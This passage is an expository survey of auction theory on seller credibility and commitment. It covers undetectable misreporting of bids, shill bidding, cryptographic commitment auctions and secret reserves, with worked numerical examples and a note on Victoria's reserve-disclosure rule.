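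*How Communication Improves Efficiency in Bargaining Games* finds that when laboratory subjects talk before a double auction, efficiency rises above the level possible in any equilibrium, especially if they talk face to face. Farrell and Rabin interpret an earlier version of this finding as a sign that some people tell the truth even when they would gain by lying. If bidders for a company did the same, the seller would learn more than Yan's theorem allows. However, professional bidders with advisers are probably less candid than volunteers in an experiment.

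### Other equilibria

The theorem can fail if bidders may use non-monotone strategies. In one of Yan's counterexamples, a bidder's value is 1/2, 1, 2 or 3, and c is 1.9. Bidders with values of 1 and 2 randomise between two messages, while a bidder with a value of 3 always sends the first. The seller holds an auction if both bidders send the first message, or if one sends the first and the other sends the second, and she sets different rules in each case. Two different auctions can therefore occur, which the theorem rules out.

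This example calls for caution because it has only four possible values, so the seller can charge a bidder with a value of 2 exactly that. Yan gives no such example for values that vary continuously, as they do in the main model. Yan calls such equilibria knife-edge because they require bidders to randomise with exact probabilities. That is a weaker reason for caution here, since bidders with values of 1 and 2 gain nothing whichever message they send, so small changes to the probabilities would do no harm.

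The restriction to symmetric equilibria has a larger effect on the seller's payoff. Suppose she asks only one of the two bidders whether his value is above some threshold. If he says yes, she invites both to an auction, and if he says no, she takes the outside option. The other bidder was never asked, so he has not said he is weak. Both therefore have a virtual value of 2v − 2, and she has no reason to handicap either of them. The first bidder never pays less than the threshold, so he answers honestly.

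In the example, the best threshold for this plan is about 1.37. After a weak report, an auction with both bidders would earn only about 0.93, so the seller is willing to take the outside option. Her payoff is about 1.192, which is more than the 1.139 she can earn by listening to both bidders without promising a common reserve, but less than the 1.296 she can earn with that promise.

The same outcome is an equilibrium when both bidders can speak, provided that the seller ignores the second. Farrell and Rabin point out that treating talk as meaningless is always consistent with equilibrium, but they find it implausible when the listener has good reason to believe the speaker. If the first bidder says he is weak, a second bidder with a value of 1.9 would want the seller to know that he is strong. The plan is therefore more convincing if the seller decides about the auction before the second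 bidder can speak.

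## A sealed-bid auctioneer who can misreport the other bids

Yan's seller can decide how to use what bidders tell her beforehand, but once she announces an auction, she runs it as announced. In a sealed-bid auction, bidders may be unable to check that she does. If only the auctioneer sees the bids in a second-price auction, she can overstate the second-highest one. If the bids are 0.9 and 0.5, for example, she can charge the winner 0.89 instead of 0.5.

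*Credible Auctions* (Akbarpour and Li, 2020) quotes an auctioneer in Connecticut who admitted to doing this. An elderly customer had mailed in high bids, and the auctioneer charged him his full bid on every lot, even when the second-highest bid was much lower.

Misreporting the other bids is profitable as long as bidders trust the auctioneer. In the two-bidder example with uniform values and a reserve of 1/2, bidders who believe in the second-price rule bid their values. An auctioneer who charges the winner his own bid then earns 7/12 on average, compared with 5/12 if she follows the rule. This exceeds Myerson's limit, so it cannot last once bidders understand what she does. Bidders who expect to pay their own bids bid as in a first-price auction. A bidder with value 0.9 bids about 0.59, and expected revenue falls back to 5/12.

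### Lies with an innocent explanation

Akbarpour and Li model an auctioneer who telephones the bidders one at a time. She has promised to follow rules that determine whom she calls, what she tells them, what replies they can give, and who wins and pays. Each bidder knows only what she told him, what he replied, whether he won, and what he has to pay.

A deviation from the rules is safe if no bidder can ever detect it. Whatever the bidders' values are, everything a bidder observes must be something he could have observed under the promised rules for some values of his rivals. Akbarpour and Li call this an innocent explanation. If a bidder bid 0.9, a price of 0.89 has an innocent explanation because the other bid could have been 0.89, but a price of 0.95 has none because the rules never make him pay more than he bid.

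An auction is credible if no safe deviation gives the auctioneer a higher expected revenue than following the rules, provided the bidders behave as the auction intends. A deviation is safe if each bidder has an innocent explanation for his own calls. Besides altering the final price, the auctioneer can call bidders in a different order or mislead them halfway through.

The definition matters only when bidders communicate privately with the auctioneer, because she could not lie about their bids if they all announced them publicly at the same moment. Akbarpour and Li also show that she has fewer safe deviations if groups of bidders can share what they observed afterwards. However, publishing the final price would not stop her from lying, since each losing bidder can believe that someone else made the second-highest bid.

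### A sealed bid has to be a price

An auction is static if each bidder acts only once, without knowing what the others have done. Akbarpour and Li's first uniqueness result is that the first-price auction with a reserve is the only static auction that is both credible and optimal. They assume that the bidders' values are independent and come from the same regular distribution, and that only the winner pays.

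In a credible static auction, the winner's payment can depend only on his own bid. Suppose instead that a bidder who bids 0.9 sometimes pays 0.5 and sometimes 0.7 when he wins, depending on the other bids. Whenever he owes 0.5, the auctioneer can charge him 0.7, and he will think that the other bids were higher. An optimal auction also has to sell to the bidder with the highest value, if it is above the reserve. Bidders with higher values bid more, so the highest bidder wins and pays what he bid.

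The first-price auction is credible because the auctioneer can only charge a bidder the amount he bid. She already collects the highest bid, so no safe deviation brings in more.

If losers may also have to pay, the result extends to what Akbarpour and Li call twin-bid auctions, in which each bid specifies one amount that the bidder pays if he wins and another that he pays if he loses. This class includes first-price auctions with entry fees. It also includes all-pay auctions, in which everyone pays his bid, but only if the good costs the auctioneer nothing to provide. Otherwise she would rather tell every bidder that he lost, collect the payments and keep the good.

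### An ascending auction hides what the winner would pay

An auction is strategy-proof if each bidder has a strategy that is best for him whatever the others do. Akbarpour and Li's second uniqueness result is that the ascending auction with an optimal reserve is the only auction that is credible, strategy-proof and optimal. The result still assumes that values are independent and drawn from a common regular distribution, but each bidder now has one of finitely many possible values, so that the price can rise in steps. The proof also requires a fixed order for breaking ties and excludes needlessly long ways of making a single take-it-or-leave-it offer.

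In an ascending auction, the auctioneer can still pretend that a bidder who has dropped out is bidding. Suppose there are two bidders with values uniform on [0,1], the reserve is 1/2, and one bidder drops out at 0.6. If the auctioneer follows the rules, she sells to the other bidder at 0.6. She knows only that his value is between 0.6 and 1. If she runs the price up to 0.7, he stays in and pays 0.7 with probability 3/4, and with probability 1/4 he drops out too and she keeps the good. Her expected revenue is then 0.525, which is less than the 0.6 she gets by following the rules.

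Akbarpour and Li prove that no other safe deviation would raise the auctioneer's revenue either. Whatever safe deviation she chooses, a bidder still does best by staying in until the price reaches his value. If one of these deviations raised her revenue, she could announce it as the rule, and the bidders would behave the same way. The new auction would then earn more than the optimal one, which is impossible.

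The argument depends on the reserve. Without a reserve, if one bidder dropped out at 0.2, the auctioneer would earn 0.2 by stopping there. If she ran the price up to 0.5 instead, she would sell with probability 5/8 and earn 0.31 on average. An ascending auction without a reserve is therefore not credible when the good is worth nothing to the seller. A seller who wants no reserve can use the first-price format, which is credible with any reserve.

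Other strategy-proof auctions fail because they reveal too much about a bidder who may still win. Suppose the auctioneer begins by asking each of two bidders whether his value is above 0.8. One says yes, and the other later drops out at 0.6. The auctioneer can then pretend that the second bidder stayed in until 0.8, without any risk of losing the sale. In an ascending auction, everyone who can still win gives the same answer by accepting the current price. In a second-price auction, at the other extreme, bidders reveal their exact values immediately. Akbarpour and Li construct a profitable safe deviation for every strategy-proof auction that separates possible winners too early. In some of these auctions, the auctioneer has to start lying partway through, because a lie that began at the end would have no innocent explanation.

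### Credibility without a loss of revenue

In the earlier cases, the seller's inability to commit usually lowered her revenue. Here it doesn't have to, because she can choose a format in which she has no reason to cheat. With two uniform bidders and a reserve of 1/2, all the standard formats earn the commitment benchmark of 5/12.

| Format | One round | Strategy-proof | Credible | Revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
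| First-price | yes | no | yes | 5/12 |
| Second-price, if the seller obeys the rules | yes | yes | no | 5/12 |
| Ascending | no | yes | yes | 5/12 |
| Dutch (descending) | no | no | yes | 5/12 |

The seller gives up either truthful bidding, as in the first-price auction, or a single round, as in the ascending auction. An ascending auction with prices rising from 0.50 to 1.00 in steps of 0.01 can last 50 steps, and smaller steps make it longer. Online advertising auctions have to finish within milliseconds, so they cannot use this format.

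Akbarpour and Li extend the ascending auction to bidders whose values come from different distributions. In the earlier example with values uniform on [0,1] and [0,2], the seller can raise both prices together, keeping the second bidder's price the required 1/2 above the first's. She could safely lie about these prices but has no reason to, because the announced prices already maximize her revenue. She can therefore credibly turn down a higher bid in favor of a lower one. A static auction can also be credible and earn as much, but only if losers pay too.

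Requiring the auction to be credible lowers the seller's revenue when bidders' values are correlated. Crémer and McLean's full-commitment mechanisms extract the whole surplus by making each bidder's payment depend on what the others report, so the auctioneer gains by misreporting those reports to the bidder. Akbarpour and Li find that holding several rounds does not in general solve this problem.

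### Do sellers cheat when they can?

If bidders expect an auctioneer to cheat as much as she can, a second-price auction should turn into a first-price auction. Dianat and Freer (2023), in *Credibility in second-price auctions*, tested this prediction in a laboratory at the University of East Anglia with 285 participants. Each auction had two buyers and one seller, who kept the revenue. The buyers' values were whole numbers between 0 and 100, all equally likely. Everyone played ten rounds, with new, anonymous partners in each, so sellers could not build a reputation.

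There were three versions of the experiment:

- In the first-price auction (72 participants), the higher bidder won and paid his bid. The seller had nothing to decide.
- In the enforced second-price auction (69 participants), the higher bidder won and paid the lower bid. Again the seller had nothing to decide.
- In the unenforced second-price auction (144 participants), the instructions gave the second-price rule, but the seller saw both bids and could choose either buyer as the winner and any price up to that buyer's bid.

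| | Predicted bid, share of value | Actual bid, share of value | Predicted revenue | Actual revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-price | 0.50 | 0.74 | 33 | 50 |
| Enforced second-price | 1.00 | 1.01 | 33 | 36 |
| Unenforced second-price | 0.50 | 0.83 | 33 | 53 |

Buyers in the first-price auction bid much more than theory predicts, as they usually do in experiments, so comparing bids across the versions is more informative than comparing them with theory. Bids in the unenforced auction were significantly higher than in the first-price auction and significantly lower than in the enforced one.

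The buyers' caution matched what the sellers did. Of the 48 sellers in the unenforced auction, 45 overcharged at least once and 23 overcharged every time, but only six always charged the winner his full bid. On average, sellers took 60 percent of the difference between the two bids. A risk-neutral buyer who expects this should bid about 0.63 of his value, compared with 0.50 in a first-price auction.

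Dianat and Freer attribute the sellers' restraint to a dislike of breaking rules. They tested this with 72 new participants, who played the unenforced auction with instructions that did not mention the second-price rule. Sellers had the same powers as before but now took 87 percent of the difference between the bids. Buyers bid 0.75 of their values, not significantly different from the 0.74 in the first-price auction. If sellers had held back only out of generosity, removing the rule from the instructions should have made no difference. But sellers may also have used the rule to judge what price was fair, and the experiment does not separate this effect from a dislike of breaking the rule.

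Large sellers may be more willing to cheat than the participants in the experiment, where twenty tokens were worth only £1 and cheating brought in little money. Participants became more likely to overcharge as the difference between the bids grew. Sellers who were free to cheat earned 53 tokens a round on average, compared with 36 for those who were not, but this does not show that real sellers would benefit from the same freedom. Dianat and Freer assigned each participant to a format, whereas real bidders can avoid an auctioneer they distrust.

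### Sellers who keep asking for better offers

Akbarpour and Li's auctioneer can lie about the bids, but she has to conclude the sale once she has collected them. In McAdams and Schwarz (2007), *Credible Sales Mechanisms and Intermediaries*, the seller cannot commit to concluding the sale and can always ask for another round of offers. Buyers who expect this hold back their best offers, which gives her a reason to keep asking, even though each round costs her something.

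McAdams and Schwarz's *Web Appendix* gives figures for two bidders with uniform values. If one more round would cost the seller more than 1/2, buyers believe she will stop after the first, and she earns 1/3, as in a first-price auction with no reserve. If each round costs almost nothing and she has no reputation for stopping, she earns about 1/6, because offers rise through a long series of rounds and the small costs add up to half of what the auction would otherwise have earned. Her earnings are then 60 percent below the benchmark of 5/12, while a seller who can keep to today's rules loses at most 20 percent.

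Selling repeatedly can restore the auctioneer's ability to commit. Suppose a new pair of buyers arrives every period and knows how she has treated earlier ones. To maintain a reserve of 1/2, she must refuse an offer just below 1/2 from the only interested buyer, which costs her about 1/2 today. If she accepts, future buyers stop believing that any of her decisions are final.

When extra rounds are cheap, this would lower her revenue from 5/12 to 1/6 in every later sale, so she keeps the promise if δ is above 2/3. When they are expensive, her revenue would fall only to 1/3, so δ must be at least 6/7. As with the reputational equilibria for a single buyer, a worse punishment makes the promise easier to keep. For a seller without a reputation, *Credible Sales Mechanisms and Intermediaries* suggests hiring an intermediary who has a valuable reputation to protect or who gains little from a higher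 price.

*Auction Design Without Commitment* (Vartiainen 2013) lets the seller hold new auctions as often as she likes, at no cost. A trusted intermediary collects the bids and publishes some information about them. The seller can then reject the result and use what she has learned to design another auction, and buyers can leave at any time. Vartiainen finds that the only mechanism the seller can commit to is an English auction, or an equivalent such as eBay's proxy bidding, in which the website automatically raises each bidder's offer up to a secret maximum.

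Suppose the two bidders' values are 0.9 and 0.5. If the intermediary published both, the seller would cancel the sale and ask the first bidder for 0.9. In an English auction, she learns only that the first bidder's value is at least 0.5. If she asked him for more, he could refuse, knowing that she can immediately lower her price. As in Coase's conjecture, she can then get no more than the lowest value he might have. That is 0.5, which is already the auction price, so she accepts it.

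Akbarpour and Li's model and Vartiainen's therefore both lead to an ascending auction, but with different reserves. Akbarpour and Li's seller can refuse to sell below the optimal reserve, and she needs that reserve to remove the temptation to cheat. Vartiainen's seller cannot maintain any reserve above her own value, so with two bidders whose values are uniformly distributed, she earns about 1/3.

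Vartiainen suggests that this may help explain why online auctions so often use the English format, which almost 90 percent of them used in a survey from 2000. But the format is also easy for bidders to understand, so its popularity is weak evidence for this explanation. The result requires the intermediary to keep the winner's maximum bid secret from the seller. It also assumes a stationarity condition, which prevents the seller from changing her plans in response to information that does not affect anyone's payoff.

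### Bidders who do not exist

A seller can also cheat by bidding on her own good under another name, which is called shill bidding. Zeng (2025), in *Identity-Compatible Auctions*, cites an estimate that about 9 percent of the bidders in a sample of eBay Motors auctions were shills, and that 22 percent of the listings contained shill bids. Auctioneers in salesrooms sometimes announce bids that nobody has made. New York City used to allow this only below the seller's secret reserve, but repealed the limit in 2022. Major auction houses have said they intend to keep observing it.

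With private values, a shill bid can resemble a late reserve price. Komo, Kominers and Roughgarden (2024), in *Shill-Proof Auctions*, explain that the two differ in what the seller knows when she sets them. They call an auction weakly shill-proof if it has an equilibrium in which she expects no gain from shill bids, given what she learns during the auction. It is strongly shill-proof if she could not gain even if she knew every bidder's value from the start.

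The English auction with an optimal reserve is weakly shill-proof because a seller who runs up the price risks losing a good sale. It is not strongly shill-proof, because a seller who knew that the bidders' values were 0.9 and 0.5 would bid the price up to just below 0.9.

Komo and colleagues prove that among optimal public auctions, in which everyone sees every action, only the Dutch auction is strongly shill-proof. The first bid ends a Dutch auction, so a seller who places a shill bid keeps the good. In any other public format, a shill can at some point show interest without ending the auction, which either raises the price real bidders must beat or makes them think they face more competition.

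If a seller forgoes a reserve to be sure of a sale, an English auction is not even weakly shill-proof, because she gains by bidding the price up to the best reserve herself. Komo and colleagues show that an auction that always sells to the bidder with the highest value, and is shill-proof without fine-tuning to the distribution of values, must turn into a Dutch auction when nobody is willing to pay the best reserve. A fish market in Honolulu works roughly like this. The auctioneer starts at an intermediate price, which rises if someone bids and falls if nobody does.

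These results do not cover a seller who inflates the apparent number of bidders, because they fix the number of potential bidders and the real ones do not know who else is real. Zeng considers a seller who can add as many false bidders as she likes when the number of real buyers is random. In a first-price auction without a reserve, a buyer whose value is uniform between 0 and 1 bids half of it against one rival and two thirds of it against two. If two real buyers see three bidders and believe that all of them are genuine, the seller's expected revenue rises from 1/3 to 4/9, even if the false bidder never makes a serious bid.

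Zeng's remedy is to hide the number of bidders. Buyers then bid according to how many rivals they expect, and the seller cannot change that expectation by adding false bidders. The first-price rule prevents her from raising the winner's payment afterwards. Zeng proves that a first-price auction with Myerson's reserve and a hidden number of bidders is essentially the only optimal auction that deters false bidders on both sides and never makes anyone pay more than the good is worth to him.

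If the number of bidders is public, no optimal auction can do this. When Zeng also lets the seller manipulate how the auction breaks ties, the seller's best option is to post a fixed price. With two buyers whose values are uniform between 0 and 1, the best posted price is about 0.58 and earns 0.385, about 8 percent less than the optimal auction.

Buyers also have reasons to invent rivals. In an all-pay auction, a buyer who makes it look as if there are more bidders can discourage real competitors from bidding aggressively, because they would have to pay their bids even if they lost.

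### Sealed commitments and fines

Akbarpour and Li's results rule out an optimal auction that is static, strategy-proof and credible at once. Ferreira and Weinberg (2020), in *Credible, Truthful, and Two-Round (Optimal) Auctions via Cryptographic Commitments*, come close to this by adding a second round and a cryptographic commitment scheme. A bidder turns his bid and a random number into a code. Nobody can work out the bid from the code, and the bidder cannot later claim that the code stood for a different bid.

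A simple version of their auction has four steps:

1. Each bidder sends the auctioneer a code for his bid.
2. She forwards all the codes to all the bidders.
3. Each bidder reveals his bid and his random number, so that anyone can check them against his code.
4. She forwards these as well, and the winner pays according to Myerson's rule, which is a second-price auction with a reserve when the bidders are alike.

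The auctioneer can no longer invent a bid of 0.89 after seeing a bid of 0.9, because she would have had to send out its code beforehand. But she can send out codes for several false bids and later reveal only the useful ones. Real bidders sometimes lose their connection, so the auction cannot stop whenever someone fails to reveal a bid, and it counts the missing bid as zero.

Ferreira and Weinberg give an example with one real buyer, who is equally likely to have a value of 1 or 2. The reserve is 1, and an honest auctioneer earns 1. A dishonest auctioneer can submit a false bid of 2. If the buyer bid 2, she reveals the false bid, and he wins the tie and pays 2. If he bid 1, she conceals it and he pays 1. She earns 1.5 on average.

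The auction therefore adds a fine for every bid that someone commits to but does not reveal, and the winner receives the money. With a fine of 1, the auctioneer no longer gains from submitting a false bid. If the buyer bid 1, the auctioneer can reveal her false bid and make no sale, or conceal it, collect 1 from the buyer and pay 1 back as the fine. Either way she earns nothing from this buyer, and her average revenue falls to 1, the same as if she had been honest. To collect such a fine from an anonymous bidder, an auction site would have to take a deposit in advance.

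The required size of the fine depends on how often very high values occur. Ferreira and Weinberg measure this by how quickly the virtual value rises with v. A distribution is α-strongly regular if the virtual value rises by at least α for each unit of v. Ordinary regularity is the case α = 0. At α = 1 the distribution has a monotone hazard rate, meaning that f(v)/(1 − F(v)) never falls as v increases. The uniform and exponential distributions both have this property.

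With a monotone hazard rate, a fine equal to the reserve price is enough to deter misreporting, for any number of bidders. For one buyer with a uniform value, the fine is 1/2. If the auctioneer commits to a false bid of x above 1/2, she earns x when the buyer's value exceeds x. When his value is between 1/2 and x, she can sell to him at 1/2 only by paying a fine of 1/2, which leaves her with nothing. Her expected revenue is therefore x(1 − x), which is never more than the 1/4 she would earn honestly.

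If α is between 0 and 1, high values are more common and the auctioneer is more willing to risk a fine. With one buyer, a larger fine still removes the temptation to cheat. At α = 1/2, a fine of eight times the reserve price is enough. With several bidders, she can still gain a little by cheating under some distributions, however large the fine. Ferreira and Weinberg prove that, for any ε above zero, a large enough fine makes honest revenue at least a fraction 1 − ε of what she could get by cheating. With two bidders, α = 1/2 and ε = 0.01, the fine in their proof is 6,400 times the reserve price. A smaller fine might also work, but a deposit close to that size would drive bidders away.

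For some regular distributions, no fine deters the auctioneer from making false bids, even with a single buyer. Suppose the buyer's value exceeds x with probability 1/x, for any x of 1 or more. Every posted price of at least 1 earns 1 on average. The auctioneer can commit to ten false bids, each a hundred times the one before, with the lowest far above the fine. If the buyer's bid turns out to be above the lowest false bid, she reveals every false bid below his and conceals the rest. Otherwise she reveals them all and keeps the good. She seldom pays a fine, because the buyer's value is rarely above the lowest false bid. Each false bid acts almost like a separate posted price and adds nearly 1 to her average revenue. She earns at least 9.8 on average, and with more false bids she could earn as much as she liked.

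The auction is also slightly harder on bidders than an ordinary second-price auction. Bidding one's value is best if the others reveal their bids, but not against every possible strategy, because a rival could decide whether to reveal his bid based on the codes he has received. An honest bidder who loses his connection between the two rounds has to pay the fine.

Komo and colleagues mention later work on cryptographic auctions by Essaidi and colleagues (2022) and by Chitra and colleagues (2023). Essaidi and colleagues drop the two-round limit. Their auction combines rising prices with sealed commitments. It is credible for any distribution with a finite optimal reserve, and its expected number of rounds stays constant. Chitra and colleagues keep two rounds but have bidders post their messages on a public channel, such as a blockchain, where the auctioneer can add false bids but cannot block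 or alter real ones. This removes the small gain the auctioneer could still get from cheating when there are several bidders and α is above zero.

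## A seller whose own cost is secret

A seller's cost is whatever she gives up by selling, such as the value of staying in her house or an offer from another buyer. In Akbarpour and Li's model, every bidder knows this cost and can work out which reserve she ought to set. But someone selling a house usually knows better than any buyer how little she would accept. *Dynamic Threats to Credible Auctions* (Banchio, Skrzypacz and Yang, 2025) makes the seller's cost private and keeps the rest of the model. She still talks to the bidders one at a time and can break her rules whenever no bidder could detect it.

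The optimal reserve rises with the seller's cost. When values are uniform on [0,1], it is halfway between her cost and 1. With full commitment, her cost being private would not matter, because she could promise to use the optimal reserve for whatever cost she has. Without commitment, she can quote different reserves to different bidders. Each bidder has an innocent explanation for the reserve he hears, since it would be optimal for a seller with some other cost.

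### Raising the reserve for the second bidder

Suppose each of two bidders is equally likely to value the good at 1 or 2, and the seller's cost is either 0 or 0.7. If her cost is 0.7, her optimal reserve is 2. If her cost is 0, a reserve of 1 is optimal, and a bidder with value 1 then bids 1 while a bidder with value 2 bids 5/3. A bid of 5/3 wins with probability 3/4, so the bidder's expected gain is 1/4. If he bid 1 instead, he would gain 1 with probability 1/4, so his expected gain would be the same.

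Now suppose the cost is 0 and the first bidder has bid 5/3. If the seller follows the rules, she quotes the second bidder a reserve of 1. He bids at most 5/3, so she earns 5/3, or about 1.67. If she tells him that the reserve is 2, he bids 2 with probability 1/2 and otherwise declines, which leaves her with the first bid. Her expected payoff is

1/2 × 5/3 + 1/2 × 2 = 11/6,

or about 1.83. The second bidder believes that her cost is 0.7. If the first bidder loses, he can believe that his rival also bid 5/3 and won the tie.

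If the first bid is 1, this lie also raises the seller's expected payoff, from 4/3 to 3/2. If bidders trusted her, she would therefore earn 5/3 on average by lying, compared with 3/2 by following the rules.

A first bidder who foresees the lie bids less. Suppose his value is 2 and he expects her to lie only after a high bid. A high bid then wins only if the other bidder's value is 1, so it wins with probability 1/2 instead of 3/4. He could get an expected gain of 1/4 by bidding 1, so he will pay at most 3/2. If he expects her to lie whatever he bids, a bid of 1 wins as often as a higher one, so he bids 1.

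The seller's average revenue then falls back to 3/2. She loses nothing compared with the honest auction because this example has only two values. At a cost of 0, she is indifferent about selling to a bidder with value 1, whose virtual value is zero. Banchio and colleagues point out that she could therefore use a reserve of 2 at either cost, which makes the auction credible because there is no other reserve she could pretend to have.

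This solution no longer works when values and costs vary continuously, since each cost then has its own optimal reserve. Take two bidders with uniform values and a seller with a cost of 0, whose reserve is 0.5. The highest bid anyone makes is 0.625. If the first bidder bids that much, the second bidder's bid cannot raise the seller's revenue under the rules. But if she pretends her cost is 0.6 and quotes the second bidder a reserve of 0.8, her expected revenue rises from 0.625 to 0.661.

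The seller can tell a smaller lie without risk by setting the last bidder's reserve equal to the best bid so far. A bidder whose value is below that bid would not have beaten it anyway, and one whose value is above it bids more than he would have at the original reserve.

### Lowering the reserve for the last bidder

If all the earlier bidders decline, the seller does best to tell the opposite lie and pretend that her cost is slightly lower than it is, which lowers the reserve. Myerson's reserve does not depend on the number of bidders, so it would still be the best price to ask if the last bidder knew that he was alone. But he thinks he has rivals, and if his value is high, he bids well above the reserve to beat them. Lowering the reserve therefore reduces his bid by less than the full cut, and it makes a sale more likely.

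Banchio and colleagues prove that in any optimal first-price auction, the seller can, with probability 1, profit from one of the two lies without being detected. Their proof assumes that the bidders' values come from the same regular distribution and that both values and costs can fall anywhere between 0 and 1.

The second lie also undermines the Dutch auction. The first acceptance ends the auction, so the seller cannot use it to raise the reserve for another bidder, but she can still learn that the others have declined. Suppose again that the values are 1 and 2, and that there are three bidders, the seller's cost is 0.7, and two bidders have declined at 2. Under the rules, she offers the third bidder the good for 2 and makes an expected profit of 0.65.

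If she pretends her cost is 0 and her reserve is 1, the third bidder believes he has two active rivals. He pays about 1.86 if his value is 2, and 1 otherwise, which raises her expected profit to 0.73. With only two bidders, the lie would lower her expected profit to 0.63, because a bidder who expects a single rival pays only 5/3. Bidders who foresee the lie bid less, as in the first-price auction.

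### Why no single-round auction works

The main theorem of Banchio and colleagues is that no static mechanism is both optimal and credible when the seller's cost is private. The problem with the first-price auction is not enough to prove this, because the seller might use other payment rules or hide her cost from the bidders.

Charging losing bidders does not help. In an optimal mechanism, a seller whose cost is close to the highest possible value earns almost nothing. If losers had to pay, she would rather claim a lower cost, collect their payments, tell each bidder that someone else won, and keep the good. So only the winner can pay, and by Akbarpour and Li's argument he must pay his own bid.

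The seller could still hide her cost by offering the same list of permitted bids whatever her cost is, which would leave her no false cost to claim, and in fact she has to do this. Suppose the highest permitted bid were 0.6 at one cost and 0.7 at another. A seller with the first cost who already had a bid of 0.6 would offer the last bidder the list that goes up to 0.7, since only that list could bring her more. The highest permitted bid must therefore be the same at every cost.

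Bidders must also choose the highest bid equally often under every list, because otherwise a seller holding the second-highest bid would switch to the list that produced the highest bid more often. The same reasoning applies to each lower bid in turn. So if the auction treats bidders alike and only the winner pays, every credible static auction is equivalent to a first-price auction with one public list of permitted bids. The seller keeps the good if no bid exceeds her cost.

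Such an auction cannot be optimal, because all sellers whose costs are below the lowest permitted bid sell equally often, while in the optimal auction sellers with higher costs sell less often.

### What a secret reserve can recover

Because the seller can reject every bid, she effectively has a secret reserve price equal to her cost. Her cost can therefore affect the outcome after the bids are in, when she can no longer use it to manipulate the bidding.

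Banchio and colleagues show how to make better use of this freedom. Suppose there are two bidders with uniform values, and the seller's cost is equally likely to be 0 or 0.5. With full commitment, she would set a reserve of 0.5 if her cost is 0 and 0.75 if it is 0.5. If she must use one public reserve and always accepts the best bid, she should set it at 0.625, the reserve for her average cost.

She does better if she also permits a bid of exactly 0.5, but no bids between 0.5 and 0.625. Bidders with values from 0.5 to about 0.717 bid 0.5, and those with higher values bid at least 0.625. A seller with a cost of 0 accepts either kind of bid, while one with a cost of 0.5 rejects bids of 0.5. Without the gap, a bidder could offer slightly more than 0.5 and a seller with a cost of 0.5 would accept.

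| Two uniform bidders, cost 0 or 0.5 | Expected profit | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Full commitment | 0.266 | 0 |
| Public reserve of 0.625 | 0.246 | 7% |
| Bids of 0.5, or 0.625 and above | 0.263 | 1% |

The theorem implies that the seller must lose some profit, but in this case the loss is small. She could also credibly post a price and withdraw it if her cost is higher, or make final offers to one buyer after another. A posted price is never the best credible static auction, because adding a slightly higher permitted bid always raises profit.

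Sellers often keep their reserves secret, but theorists have several explanations. Balzer and Rosato (2022), in *Never Say Never*, consider bidders who dislike losing something they expected to win. A secret, random reserve gives even weak bidders some hope of winning, so they become attached to the good and bid more. Their leading example is house auctions in Queensland, where buyers may learn whether a reserve exists but not how high it is. These are usually open ascending auctions, so the seller's temptation to vary the reserve between sealed bids cannot explain the secrecy there.

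A secret reserve may also affect later negotiations. *Setting Optimal Reserve Prices using Fine-Tuned Language Models* (Foster and Ødegaard, 2026) studies an American used-car site where a seller whose secret reserve is not met can negotiate with the highest bidder. If she can make a final offer equal to her reserve, she earns as much as she would by committing to a public reserve. If she has no bargaining power, her best reserve is her own value for the car. Foster and Ødegaard cite evidence from wholesale car auctions that sellers' bargaining power is between these two cases.

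### Why the ascending auction survives

An ascending auction can use the optimal reserve for the seller's actual cost and still be credible, even if she conducts it by private telephone calls. Whatever she says about her cost or the other bidders, each bidder does best to stay in until the price reaches his value, so Akbarpour and Li's argument that no undetectable lie can raise her profit still applies. (The proof assumes finitely many possible values and costs.)

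The seller still seems to have a reason to use one bidder's offer to set a higher reserve for another. Suppose values are uniform, her cost is 0, and the first bidder has agreed to pay 0.6. If she treats 0.6 as her cost, she asks the second bidder for 0.8. If the second bidder refuses, she sells to the first at 0.6. She earns 0.64 on average.

But the first bidder might pay more than 0.6, and in an ascending auction the seller can go back to him. If she asks the second bidder only to beat 0.6, and lets the two compete if he agrees, she earns 0.653. The rules already require this. In a first-price auction she cannot go back, so she tries to get more from the second bidder.

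Banchio and colleagues suggest that this helps explain why informal sales often involve several rounds of offers. The Dutch auction shows that additional rounds alone are not enough.

### Announcing the reserve publicly

The seller can make the optimal first-price auction credible by announcing her reserve publicly before she speaks to any bidder. She can choose the reserve that suits her cost, but she can no longer change it for the last bidder.

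A public deadline can have the same effect. If the seller announces that she will accept bids only at noon on Sunday, she can tell each bidder the reserve privately beforehand, as long as she collects no replies until then. Publishing all the bids and bidders' names afterwards can even make a second-price auction credible, if she cannot invent bidders.

Since October 1, 2026, the Australian state of Victoria has required such announcements for house auctions. Agents must publish the reserve as a single figure at least seven days beforehand, or the auction cannot legally go ahead (Scott, 2026, *The Block's auction day is almost here*). The government wants to stop agents from advertising misleadingly low prices. An open ascending auction is credible without the rule, but the rule also covers fixed-date sales (Crotty, 2026, *Reserve prices go public*). A fixed-date sale in which buyers submit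 private offers by a closing date resembles the first-price auction in the theory.

An industry body has warned that the rule could push sellers towards less transparent kinds of sale (Martin, 2026, *REIV urges rethink as Vic auction reforms loom amid soft clearance rates*). Others want sellers to be allowed to lower the reserve during the seven days in response to feedback from open homes (Lauer, 2026, *‘Reserve too high’*). A public reduction would apply to every bidder, so the seller still could not quote different reserves to different people. But buyers who expected a reduction would have a reason to hide their interest at the open home.

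Announcements have other drawbacks. A seller may want to keep the sale itself secret, and losing bidders may not want their bids published. A public reserve can also change buyers' beliefs about the good. *Reserve Price Signaling With Public Information* (2026) models online car auctions in which the reserve signals the seller's private information about quality. The signaling lowers both her payoff and the chance of a sale, and simulations suggest that a secret reserve would raise both.

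### A private deal before the announcement

Bidders can check a public announcement, but they may not know whether the seller made a deal with someone beforehand. In the example with values of 1 and 2, suppose her cost is 0 and she privately offers the first bidder a choice before announcing the reserve:

- If he bids 1, she will announce a reserve of 1 and run the usual auction.
- If he bids 1.48, she will announce a reserve of 2. If the other bidder doesn't meet it, she will secretly sell to the first bidder for 1.48.

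If the first bidder's value is 2, he expects to gain at most 0.25 in the original auction. Under the deal he gains 0.52 with probability 1/2, or 0.26 on average, so he accepts. The seller's expected payoff from facing such a bidder rises from 1.67 to 1.74. Both gains come at the expense of the second bidder, who, if his value is also 2, now has to pay 2 instead of having an even chance of buying for 5/3. If the first bidder's value is 1, he chooses the first option and nothing changes.

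The deal works only if the second bidder doesn't know about it. If he did, he would take an announced reserve of 1 as a sign that his rival was weak, and would bid 1 instead of 5/3.

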